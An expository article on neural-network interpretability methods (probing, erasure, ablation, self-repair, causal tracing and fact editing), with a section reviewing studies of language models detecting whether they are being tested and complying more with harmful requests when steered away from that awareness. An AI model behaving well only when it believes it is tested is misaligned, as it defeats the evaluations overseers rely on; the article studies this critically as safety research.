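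Another approach penalises the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first few labels in full, and both sides train the same probe on them. The probe's predictions then shorten the message for the next batch, and the process repeats. The total message is short if the probe learns the labels from a few examples, and long if it has to memorise thousands of separate words, even if it ends up just as accurate.

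Both measures are better than raw mutual information for comparing layers, but they still measure the information that could be extracted from a layer, whether or not the network uses it. In the four-unit network, the unread copy C gets the maximum score on both.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang had already proposed a simpler check on memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag the same wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always count as a verb, and "quickly" as a comma. These tags have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can only learn them word by word. They call predicting these tags a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

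| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer.

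That explanation also shows a weakness of control tasks. A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations identify the word, so a high score on random tags partly reflects the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.5 percent on random tags. Control tasks would rank it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

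Researchers still use control tasks, but they now design the random labels to preserve a shortcut they suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, so position still predicted them. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

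### Properties that a task does not need

Even a selective probe may find information that the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues, in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), tested this with natural language inference, in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a model on data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the decision, and probes still found that property in the model. Much of the information came from the model's initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. In artificial tasks, probes could recover a property well above chance even when it varied at random in the training data.

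Representing such a property barely hurts the model's performance, so training does little to remove the information. Many properties that a probe finds could therefore resemble unit C.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing the property and observing what the model does without it. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed from every activation the component along the direction it had found, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property. If w is a direction of length 1, each step replaces h with

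h′ = h − (h · w)w

The model then predicts words from the altered activations. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the argument into four checks. The model should contain information about the property, removing that information should worsen its predictions, removing the same amount of random information should worsen them less, and adding the property back should restore them.

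Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They found that a property's probing accuracy poorly predicted how much worse BERT did at filling in words without that property, so high accuracy didn't mean that BERT used the property.

Many researchers remove only the first direction a probe finds, but it matters that the removal is repeated. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why with an activation that stores the same bit y twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe uses the first number. Removing it leaves (0, y), from which a new probe recovers y perfectly. If later layers use the first number, the model fails even though y is still present. If they use the second, the model's output doesn't change even though the model needs y. Removing one direction therefore doesn't show whether the model depends on y.

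Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on three tasks: reporting whether a string of bits so far contained an odd number of 1s, tracking the order of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets were nested. In a transformer trained on the bracket task, removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe on the same layer still scored 100 percent.

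Repeated erasure removed directions until probes failed or until 100 of the layer's 128 were gone. It eliminated 78 to 98 percent of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while removing random sets of directions of the same size eliminated at most 4 percent. On the first two tasks, removing only one direction had reduced accuracy by less than 5 percent. Taken alone, that small drop would usually suggest that the networks didn't need the information the probe had found.

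### What else erasure removes

The bracket task shows that erasing many directions can damage a network whichever directions are chosen. Jiang had to remove 100 of the 128 directions in every network, and probes could still partly recover the nesting depth. In the transformer, this eliminated 93 percent of above-chance accuracy, but removing 100 random directions eliminated 59 percent. Removing only 32 directions gave a more informative comparison, with losses of 83 percent for the targeted directions and 4 percent for random ones.

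Random directions control for the amount of information removed, but not for information correlated with the target. Suppose researchers test the four-unit network for a property z that it never uses but that matches the input x 90 percent of the time. A probe can recover z from unit A with 90 percent accuracy. To erase z, the researchers must erase A's signal, so the output stops depending on x. Erasing a random coin toss such as D does no damage, so the network seems to use z. If they then put z in A's place, the output is correct 90 percent of the time, so the fourth check also seems to support this false conclusion.

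In real text, a word's part of speech is correlated with its ending, its position and how common it is. If a model's predictions get worse when researchers erase part of speech, the model may be using any of these. More precise erasure methods, such as the two tested in the 2025 paper on amnesic probing, can reduce needless damage to the rest of the activation, but they can't separate two properties that the model stores along the same direction.

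Erasure can also leave the target partly intact. It guarantees only that linear probes fail, and later layers are nonlinear, so they may still use what remains. In one of Jiang's training runs, removing 23 directions left a new probe no better than chance at distinguishing odd counts from even ones, but the network still solved the task perfectly. The count may have survived in a form that linear probes miss, or the network may not have needed it at that layer.

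### Activity that represents a class but does not drive the answer

Contribution analysis starts from the output and works back. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure how much each unit pushes a network towards its answer. In the simplest version, the contribution of unit j to an output y is

C(j) = h(j) × ∂y/∂h(j)

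where h(j) is the unit's activation and ∂y/∂h(j) is how steeply the output changes with it. In the four-unit network with x = 1, both A and B contribute 1, while C and D contribute nothing because the output doesn't change with them. So contributions expose the unread copy, which a probe can't do, but this version doesn't separate computation from support. A version called integrated gradients adds up the effect of each unit along a path from a baseline input to the real one. If the baseline is x = 0, A changes along the path and B doesn't, so A gets all the credit. As with ablation, the result depends on what the researchers compare the activity with.

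Melander and colleagues used integrated gradients on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They looked for groups of units that tended to be active together, and separately for groups that tended to contribute to the output together. For each class, they picked the group that best matched it and ablated the group's leading units. They then compared the damage to the network's performance on that class with the damage on another class chosen at random.

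In the residual stream, activity matched the classes increasingly well towards the end of the network. But in the deeper half, ablating the units whose activity best matched a class hurt performance on the other class more. Ablating units chosen by contribution had the expected effect, which mostly grew stronger in the last layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that the most active late units work against the class they represent, perhaps as inhibitory neurons do. If so, the network uses these units' activity, unlike unit C's, but with the opposite sign from the one a probe would suggest.

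The MLPs differed in the last layers, where their activity still matched the classes well, but ablating the units chosen by either method no longer affected the target class more than other classes. Those units seem more like copies of information that the network does not use, possibly because the residual stream already holds what it needs. The test was small, with six trials per layer, each using ten classes and ten images per class. MLP effects are also hard to detect, since ablating the whole MLP in one layer reduced performance by only about 10 percent.

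### Probes for awareness of being tested

Safety researchers want to know whether language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, because test results would be misleading if a model behaved well only during tests. They call this ability evaluation awareness or test awareness. Models sometimes write that they may be in a test, but a model could recognize a test without mentioning it, so several groups have looked in models' activations for a difference between tests and ordinary use.

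Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt suggests a real user and the other suggests a test. At each layer, they computed a direction v by subtracting the average activation for the test prompts from the average for the real-user prompts. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activation with v, and a low score means the prompt resembles a test.

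They then scored 100 real requests to chatbots and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark they had not used to build the direction. The results are on the same scale as choice probability in the monkey experiments, where 0.5 is chance. For all six models, the result was above 0.7 at the best layer.

| Check | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | close to 0.5 on average | the separation depends on the chosen direction |
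| New benchmark | above 0.7 at the best layer | the direction works beyond the 16 original prompts |
| Comparison with what the model writes | about as weak a link as for random directions | no sign that the score predicts when a model mentions being tested |
| Steering, by adding the direction to the activations | more mentions of being tested | the direction can influence what a model writes |

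The random-direction check is weaker than it looks, because the average score over many random directions will be about 0.5 however easily the two sets of prompts separate. If one direction separates them with a score of 0.8, for example, the reverse direction scores 0.2. The useful measure is how much the scores of individual directions vary. Heidari and colleagues report little variation, but they don't make clear whether they averaged several directions before measuring it, which would by itself make the variation small.

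For the third check, another language model rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response to a MASK prompt showed awareness of being tested. At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses were rated 0. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe's scores never exceeded 0.19, and knowing one reduced uncertainty about the other by less than 0.06 bits.

Steering towards the test side raised the judge's average score by about 1.5 points in one model, 0.7 in another and 0.2 in a third. A fourth gave erratic results and sometimes empty responses. Heidari and colleagues list random-direction controls for the first and third checks but not for steering, where they matter just as much. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model along a random direction changed the frequency of one kind of story event by 7 to 8 percentage points. Steering along the probe's direction had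 a much larger effect, but the random comparison was needed to tell how much of that effect was specific to the probe's direction.

### Tests, or prompts that look like tests?

MASK prompts and chatbot requests differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose. Heidari and colleagues argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect these other differences because it was built from matched pairs. However, such a direction can still separate two unmatched sets of prompts by topic, style or length instead of purpose.

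*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether probes on one model, Llama 3.1 8B, detect a prompt's purpose or only its format. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and chatbot requests, classified 98.8 percent of benchmark questions as tests. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe classified 94.5 percent of those as tests too. Rewriting the requests in formal language without changing their format had almost no effect. A second probe, trained on both purposes in both formats, misclassified only 7.2 percent of the reformatted requests as tests. However, its conversational tests all came from a single dataset, so it may have learned to recognise that dataset. The results also don't show whether it would work on a third format.

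Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a widely used set of 400 test and real-use prompts. A classifier that only counted words separated the two kinds almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on the same scale, while one that used only prompt length scored 0.595. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used the same set to select its probes and compared them with classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. A length check would miss most of the surface differences that Noël found.

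Noël also adapted the control task to this kind of probe. He took the prompt pairs from an earlier study and randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as the test. The resulting directions contained no consistent information about testing, yet for four models their scores were 70 to 116 percent as far from chance as the published ones. This is partly because researchers report whichever of many layers scores farthest from chance, above or below, so even a meaningless direction has many opportunities to produce a large difference.

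The wording of the original prompts also mattered. Noël built 36 directions from different phrasings of "this is a test" and "this is real use", keeping the tasks identical. In one family of models, test awareness appeared to rise with model size under some phrasings and fall under others. Deception probes seem to be similarly sensitive to prompts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6 percent of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

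Heidari and colleagues found a direction along which activations differ between the tests and the real requests they used. The direction transfers to one new benchmark, and adding it can make some models write about being tested. The results don't show that the models normally use the direction to recognise tests, or that the models behave better because of it. Heidari and colleagues say that they have not established strategic behaviour.

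### From mentioning a test to behaving differently

Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, measured whether steering changed a model's willingness to carry out harmful requests. They trained probes to distinguish passages of written reasoning in which the model speculated that the user might be testing it from passages in which it simply worked on the task. The probes were 92.7 to 95.4 percent accurate on new passages from the same collection. Since the models were writing about tests in half of these passages, the probes may have detected the topic of the text instead of a hidden belief.

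Steering did carry over to new requests. In QwQ-32B, 22.9 percent of responses to a separate benchmark of harmful requests showed awareness of a test. Changing the model's weights along the probe's direction reduced this to zero or raised it to 54.7 percent. In Qwen3-32B, steering away from test awareness doubled how often the model carried out harmful tasks that appeared to involve real websites or organisations. Safety researchers worry about this kind of effect, but changing 800 rows of a model's weights might weaken its refusals for other reasons. The result supports test awareness as the cause only if random changes of the same size leave the refusals intact.

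These probes would be easier to judge on a model for which the correct answer is known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model built to produce a marker when it recognises a test, and checks whether probes can predict the marker. Directions from contrasting prompts, like those Heidari and colleagues used, had median scores of 0.45 to 0.56 across four sets of prompts. One reached 0.931 on a single benchmark, but all fell below chance on real chatbot requests. The best trained probe had a median of 0.661 and was statistically indistinguishable from chance on two of the four sets.

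## Removing attention heads from GPT-2: why other parts seem to compensate

Probes don't show which parts of a model produce its answer, so researchers usually look for those parts by ablation. One of the best-studied cases is a grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object.

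Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names. They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit on 99.3 percent of prompts.

They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, most of which carry out one of three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and record where. A second group passes this information to the last position in the prompt, where it makes a third group, the three name mover heads, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name instead and raise its logit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

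To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over similar prompts that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is correct but keeps the grammar of the sentence. The circuit alone still achieved 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. Because the circuit works by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make the model fail. When the researchers added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23 percent of prompts. An extra mention of John did not have this effect.

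### Backup heads and redundant copies

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, and other heads now pushed the output towards the correct name. The researchers picked the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name mover heads, though only four closely resembled name movers. One of the negative heads had also begun pushing the output towards the correct name. The change happened within a single run, so the model had no time to adapt, as an animal does when it recovers from a brain lesion.

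One way a network can survive such damage is redundancy. Suppose y = A1 OR A2, where A1 and A2 both copy the input x:

| Intervention | y when x = 0 | y when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A1 to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A1 from the opposite input | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both from the opposite input | 1 | 0 |

Zeroing either copy alone leaves y unchanged, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If both are zeroed, y no longer depends on x. Patching one copy changes y only when x is 0, because a single 1 is enough to make y equal 1. When x is 1, the other copy keeps y at 1.

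Wang and colleagues use a similar example to argue for a test they call completeness. The circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after researchers remove the same parts from both. A circuit containing only A1 would fail, because removing A1 breaks the circuit but not the model. Their own circuit has about 67 million subsets of heads, too many to test. It did well when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

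### When the direct and total effects disagree

The OR network doesn't fully match GPT-2. The backup heads in GPT-2 changed their output when the name movers were missing, but A2 has the same value whether or not A1 is there.

McGrath and colleagues studied this kind of change in a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, as it completed factual statements. They compared each attention layer's direct effect on the predicted token's logit with its total effect, which includes the response of later layers. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers after it. After they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Late MLPs, which normally lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together reversed about 70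 percent of the drop in the logit.

McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which switches off random units during training and so favors networks that still work without them. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

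Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads while several models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = (change in the correct token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair after ablating many late heads across model families. On average it was incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct contribution that was removed.

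Part of it was only rescaling. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything left counts for more:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, which looks like 0.29 of self-repair although no other part has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

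Another part of the apparent compensation came from neurons that oppose an earlier component. If a component P adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to P by subtracting 0.7, then removing P also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) described an attention head in GPT-2 Small that works like N. It is head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), one of the two negative name movers. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that word's logit. If the name movers are no longer predicting "Mary", the head has nothing to suppress. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of self-repair on the name task. The backup heads, by contrast, had no large negative effect in the intact model, but began to support the correct name once the name movers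 were removed.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream carries a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers cancel this signal once they supply a name. If the name movers were removed, the signal would remain for later heads. In support of this, backup heads began copying names when they received the residual stream that normally goes to the name movers. Because so many different processes were involved, Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single mechanism.

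### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that seem to compensate for an ablated part already oppose it in the intact model, and that ablation only releases that opposition.

Their main task was to judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single attribute, and tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its activation on the paired statement reduced the model's margin in favour of the correct answer by 53 to 57 percent.

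They then set the core to values in between and beyond. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint of the two, forcing the neuron to a value v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct answer. To do this, they replaced the unit's activation with the one it had on the paired statement, whose core they had shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, and recorded how far the margin fell. Their law is that this contribution follows a straight line:

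E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is what the unit contributes using information from outside the core, and the slope γ describes its response to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For the neuron N above, E(λ) is −0.7λ, so N opposes the answer by 0.7 in the intact model, contributes nothing at the midpoint, and supports the answer by 0.7 when the core has the partner's value.

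Of 81 units downstream of the cores, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative and 16 positive. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 91 percent of the variation in contributions at these new doses in Llama, 90 percent in Qwen, 80 percent in Gemma and 65 percent in Mistral. Beyond −1 the response levelled off and was no longer linear. Slopes tended to be steeper in units whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but the weights did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative.

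Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the name task in GPT-2 Small. They used two of the three name movers as the core and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had the steepest slope, at −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next. Two heads had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers added head 10.7 to the core. For the ten heads, the lines missed the new measurements at +½ and −½ by a median of 0.23 standard errors.

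### Counterweight or backup?

The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any smooth response is nearly straight over a short range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their extra doses lie between the fitted ones and that the results don't support a line over other smooth curves. On the true-or-false task, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new points with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had even lower error. The gradual response is still evidence against the idea that units stay unchanged until the core's signal has gone and then suddenly switch on.

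A more serious problem is that a backup can have a negative slope too. Suppose again that P adds 1 to the output, and compare two possible partners. The counterweight contributes −0.7 times P's value. The backup contributes nothing when P is 1 and 0.7 when P is 0, using information from elsewhere.

| Parts removed | Change in output with a backup | Change in output with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
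| P | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| The partner | 0 | +0.7 |
| Both | −1 | −0.3 |

Removing P alone can't distinguish a backup from a counterweight. If the backup responds gradually, its contribution is 0.7 − 0.7λ, which has the same slope as the counterweight's and differs only by a constant. Ahmad and colleagues would call both counterweights, although only the actual counterweight opposes the answer in the intact model.

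At least one unit in their data, a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral, looks like a backup. Its constant is +0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.095 when the core is at its midpoint. The paper calls some units of this sort hybrids but still counts them among the 52 counterweights.

The same reasoning applies to GPT-2's backup heads. As Ahmad and colleagues point out, replacing the core with a constant leaves later units with no information from it about which answer is correct. If a head then supports the correct name, it must have found that information elsewhere, which is what redundancy means. The new account fits head 10.7 very well, but it only redescribes the backup heads. It also covers few of the heads that most resemble name movers. Of the four that Wang and colleagues identified, one was in the same layer as the core and could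 not respond to it, two had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and one had a small negative slope. (All ten later heads had reliable slopes when the researchers used a different reference for the measurements, so the count of seven is not firm.)

We also can't infer from these results how common counterweights are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose the units for the true-or-false task based on whether their weights raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsity. The effects differ greatly in size. In Llama, swapping the core lowered the margin by 4.1 logits, summed over true and false statements. I estimate from the published slopes that the contributions of all 18 Llama counterweights together rose by only about 0.4. In Qwen, one counterweight's contribution rose by about 4.6, while the margin fell by 10.3.

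Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. But removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping an activation doesn't have to, so the two results may not conflict. The dose law has been tested on two narrow tasks, each with two possible answers, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that in other tasks some parts may really switch on after an ablation. Removing the core and the suspected compensators together, as in the last row of the table, would be a more direct test than fitting more lines.

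### What each kind of ablation measures

The concept of a dose is useful even if the law is limited, because it shows what ordinary ablations do. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. The midpoint is 3, so zero is three times as far from it as the neuron's usual value on the false statement, which makes zero a strong signal for "false". The ablation makes the model worse on true statements and may make it better on false ones. This is also why zeroing an unusually large activation can do so much damage.

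If this neuron's average over all statements is 3, mean ablation would set it to about 3, which is a dose of 0. But for another pair, with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, the same average would be a dose of −5 on the first statement. On the name task, mean ablation gave a dose outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40 percent of prompt pairs in one name mover and 8 percent in the other. With resample ablation, if half the inputs are true and half false, the dose will usually be near +1 or −1, so the doses can average 0 even though hardly any run has a dose near 0.

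*Optimal ablation for interpretability* separates the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information the part carried, and spoofing, which occurs when the replacement value gives later parts misleading information. Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage, so any extra damage from zero, the mean or a resampled value must come from spoofing. For the median component on the name task, optimal ablation did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods measured was therefore due to the replacement value.

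Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the OR network, the best constant for A1 is 0, which does no damage because A2 still works. It also misses support, since the best constant for unit B in the four-unit network is 1, the value B already has.

Researchers can also delete a part by editing the model's weights, which affects every input instead of a single run. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) compares deletion with patching, using an idealised model whose parts make independent contributions that add up to the output. Patching changes the output by the difference between a part's contributions on the two inputs, and deletion removes its whole contribution on the current input, so either can have the larger effect.

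For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two parts is above zero. Both parts are −1 on one input and 3 on another. On the first input the sum is −2, so the answer is "no". Patching either part, by replacing its value with the one from the second input, makes the sum 2 and changes the answer to "yes". Deleting either part leaves −1, so the answer stays "no". Each part therefore seems to control the decision when patched but not to matter when deleted, even though neither has compensated for the other.

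In real transformers, the parts also affect one another. Khemais found that in small trained transformers, the idealised model's predictions got worse as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ablations.

| Method | Can overstate a part's importance when | Can understate it when |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, or deletion from the weights | zero misleads later parts | another part has the same information, or rescaling amplifies what remains |
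| Mean ablation | the average is far from the part's usual values on that prompt | the part supplies a constant, or another part has the same information |
| Resample ablation | the new value points to a wrong answer | the new value points to the same answer |
| Optimal ablation | every available constant misleads later parts | the part supplies a constant, or another part has the same information |
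| Patching from the opposite input | changing any one of several parts would tip the decision | the part is similar on both inputs, or another part outweighs it |
| Direct effect alone | later parts cancel the contribution | the part works mainly through later parts |

Redundancy is the hardest of these problems to avoid, because finding it requires removing several parts at once. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing one set of three. They knew to try that set only because they had already worked out what the name movers do.

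## Tracing a fact through a language model: what causal mediation locates

On the name task, GPT-2 only has to find "Mary" in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model needs a fact that isn't in the prompt. It can only have learned that fact in training, which changes only the model's weights, so anyone who wants to correct a false or outdated fact would like to know which weights to change.

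Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for them with a method they call causal tracing. It adapts the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had used to study gender bias. Instead of changing one word to another, as from "nurse" to "man", Meng and colleagues blurred the subject of the sentence with random noise and looked for the parts of the model that could bring the right answer back. They ran the model in three ways:

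1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researchers record the residual stream at every token after every layer, and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the state from the clean run. Later layers respond to it, and the probability may recover.

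They repeated the third run for every token and layer to map where restoring a clean state helps recover the correct answer. The total effect is the drop in that answer's probability from the clean run to the corrupted one. A state's indirect effect is how much of the lost probability returns when they restore that state.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of a similar prompt, in which noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state brought the probability back to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be 0.499.

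### From a trace to a storage site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Some of the influential states were in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, as expected, because the model's answer comes from that position. The others were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 points on average.

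The residual stream includes the output of every earlier layer, so this result doesn't show which part produced the useful information. When the researchers restored the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at the last subject token, the probability rose by up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention outputs there raised it by only 1.6 points. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect.

They also restored early states at that token while freezing the MLPs there at their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLPs evidently turn information about the subject into something later layers depend on.

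Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts. On their account, a middle MLP receives a pattern that identifies the subject and adds stored information about that subject to the residual stream, and attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. Some individual traces don't fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows".

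To test the idea, they built an editing method called ROME. It treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP as a lookup table, in which a vector k stands for the subject and the product Wk for what the model recalls about it. ROME changes W slightly so that k produces a new vector, chosen to make the model answer "Paris", while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. On a standard benchmark, 99.8 percent of edits produced the new answer. Ordinary training of a single layer achieved 99.6 percent, so the stronger evidence for ROME comes from a harder test, in which its edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects.

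### Editing where the trace is weak

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where the trace is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME normally edits in this model, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the strength of the trace raised this to 94.8 percent.

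These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for a trace to predict. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, whose success varied more, and when they erased or strengthened a fact instead of replacing it. Across these conditions, the trace explained at most 3.2 percent of the variance in editing success beyond what the layer explained. It helped most in an artificial task where researchers edited the model to give the right answer even when the subject was blurred with the same noise used in tracing.

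The conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact already implied that edits would work across the middle layers, but not that they would work almost everywhere or that tracing a particular fact would help so little in choosing a layer.

### Carrying, changing and storing

A made-up network shows how tracing and editing can both succeed without finding where a fact is stored. The first layer, the recogniser, identifies the landmark in the prompt. The second, the table, looks up the landmark's city and is the only layer that stores this fact. The third, the copier, passes the city to the output. If noise obscures "Space Needle" in the prompt, restoring the output of any of the three layers brings back "Seattle". An editor can also change the answer to "Paris" at any of the three, by making the recogniser identify the Space Needle as the Eiffel Tower, by rewriting the table's entry, or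 by making the copier output "Paris" whenever it receives "Seattle".

The freezing test can distinguish the recogniser from the table, since restoring the recogniser doesn't help if the table's output is frozen. The side effects of an edit also help tell the components apart. Editing the recogniser would also change the model's answer about the Space Needle's height, and editing the copier would make the model place every other building in Seattle in Paris. Hase and colleagues measured one such side effect, changes in the answers for similar subjects, but the trace didn't predict that any better.

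Hase and colleagues interpret tracing as showing where activations carry information about a fact, and editing as showing where researchers can best change what the model expresses. The fact doesn't have to be stored in either place. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They write that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also find this puzzling, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers can badly damage it. Meng and colleagues had relied on a finding that layers can be reordered with little effect, so the two papers disagree about how interchangeable layers are.

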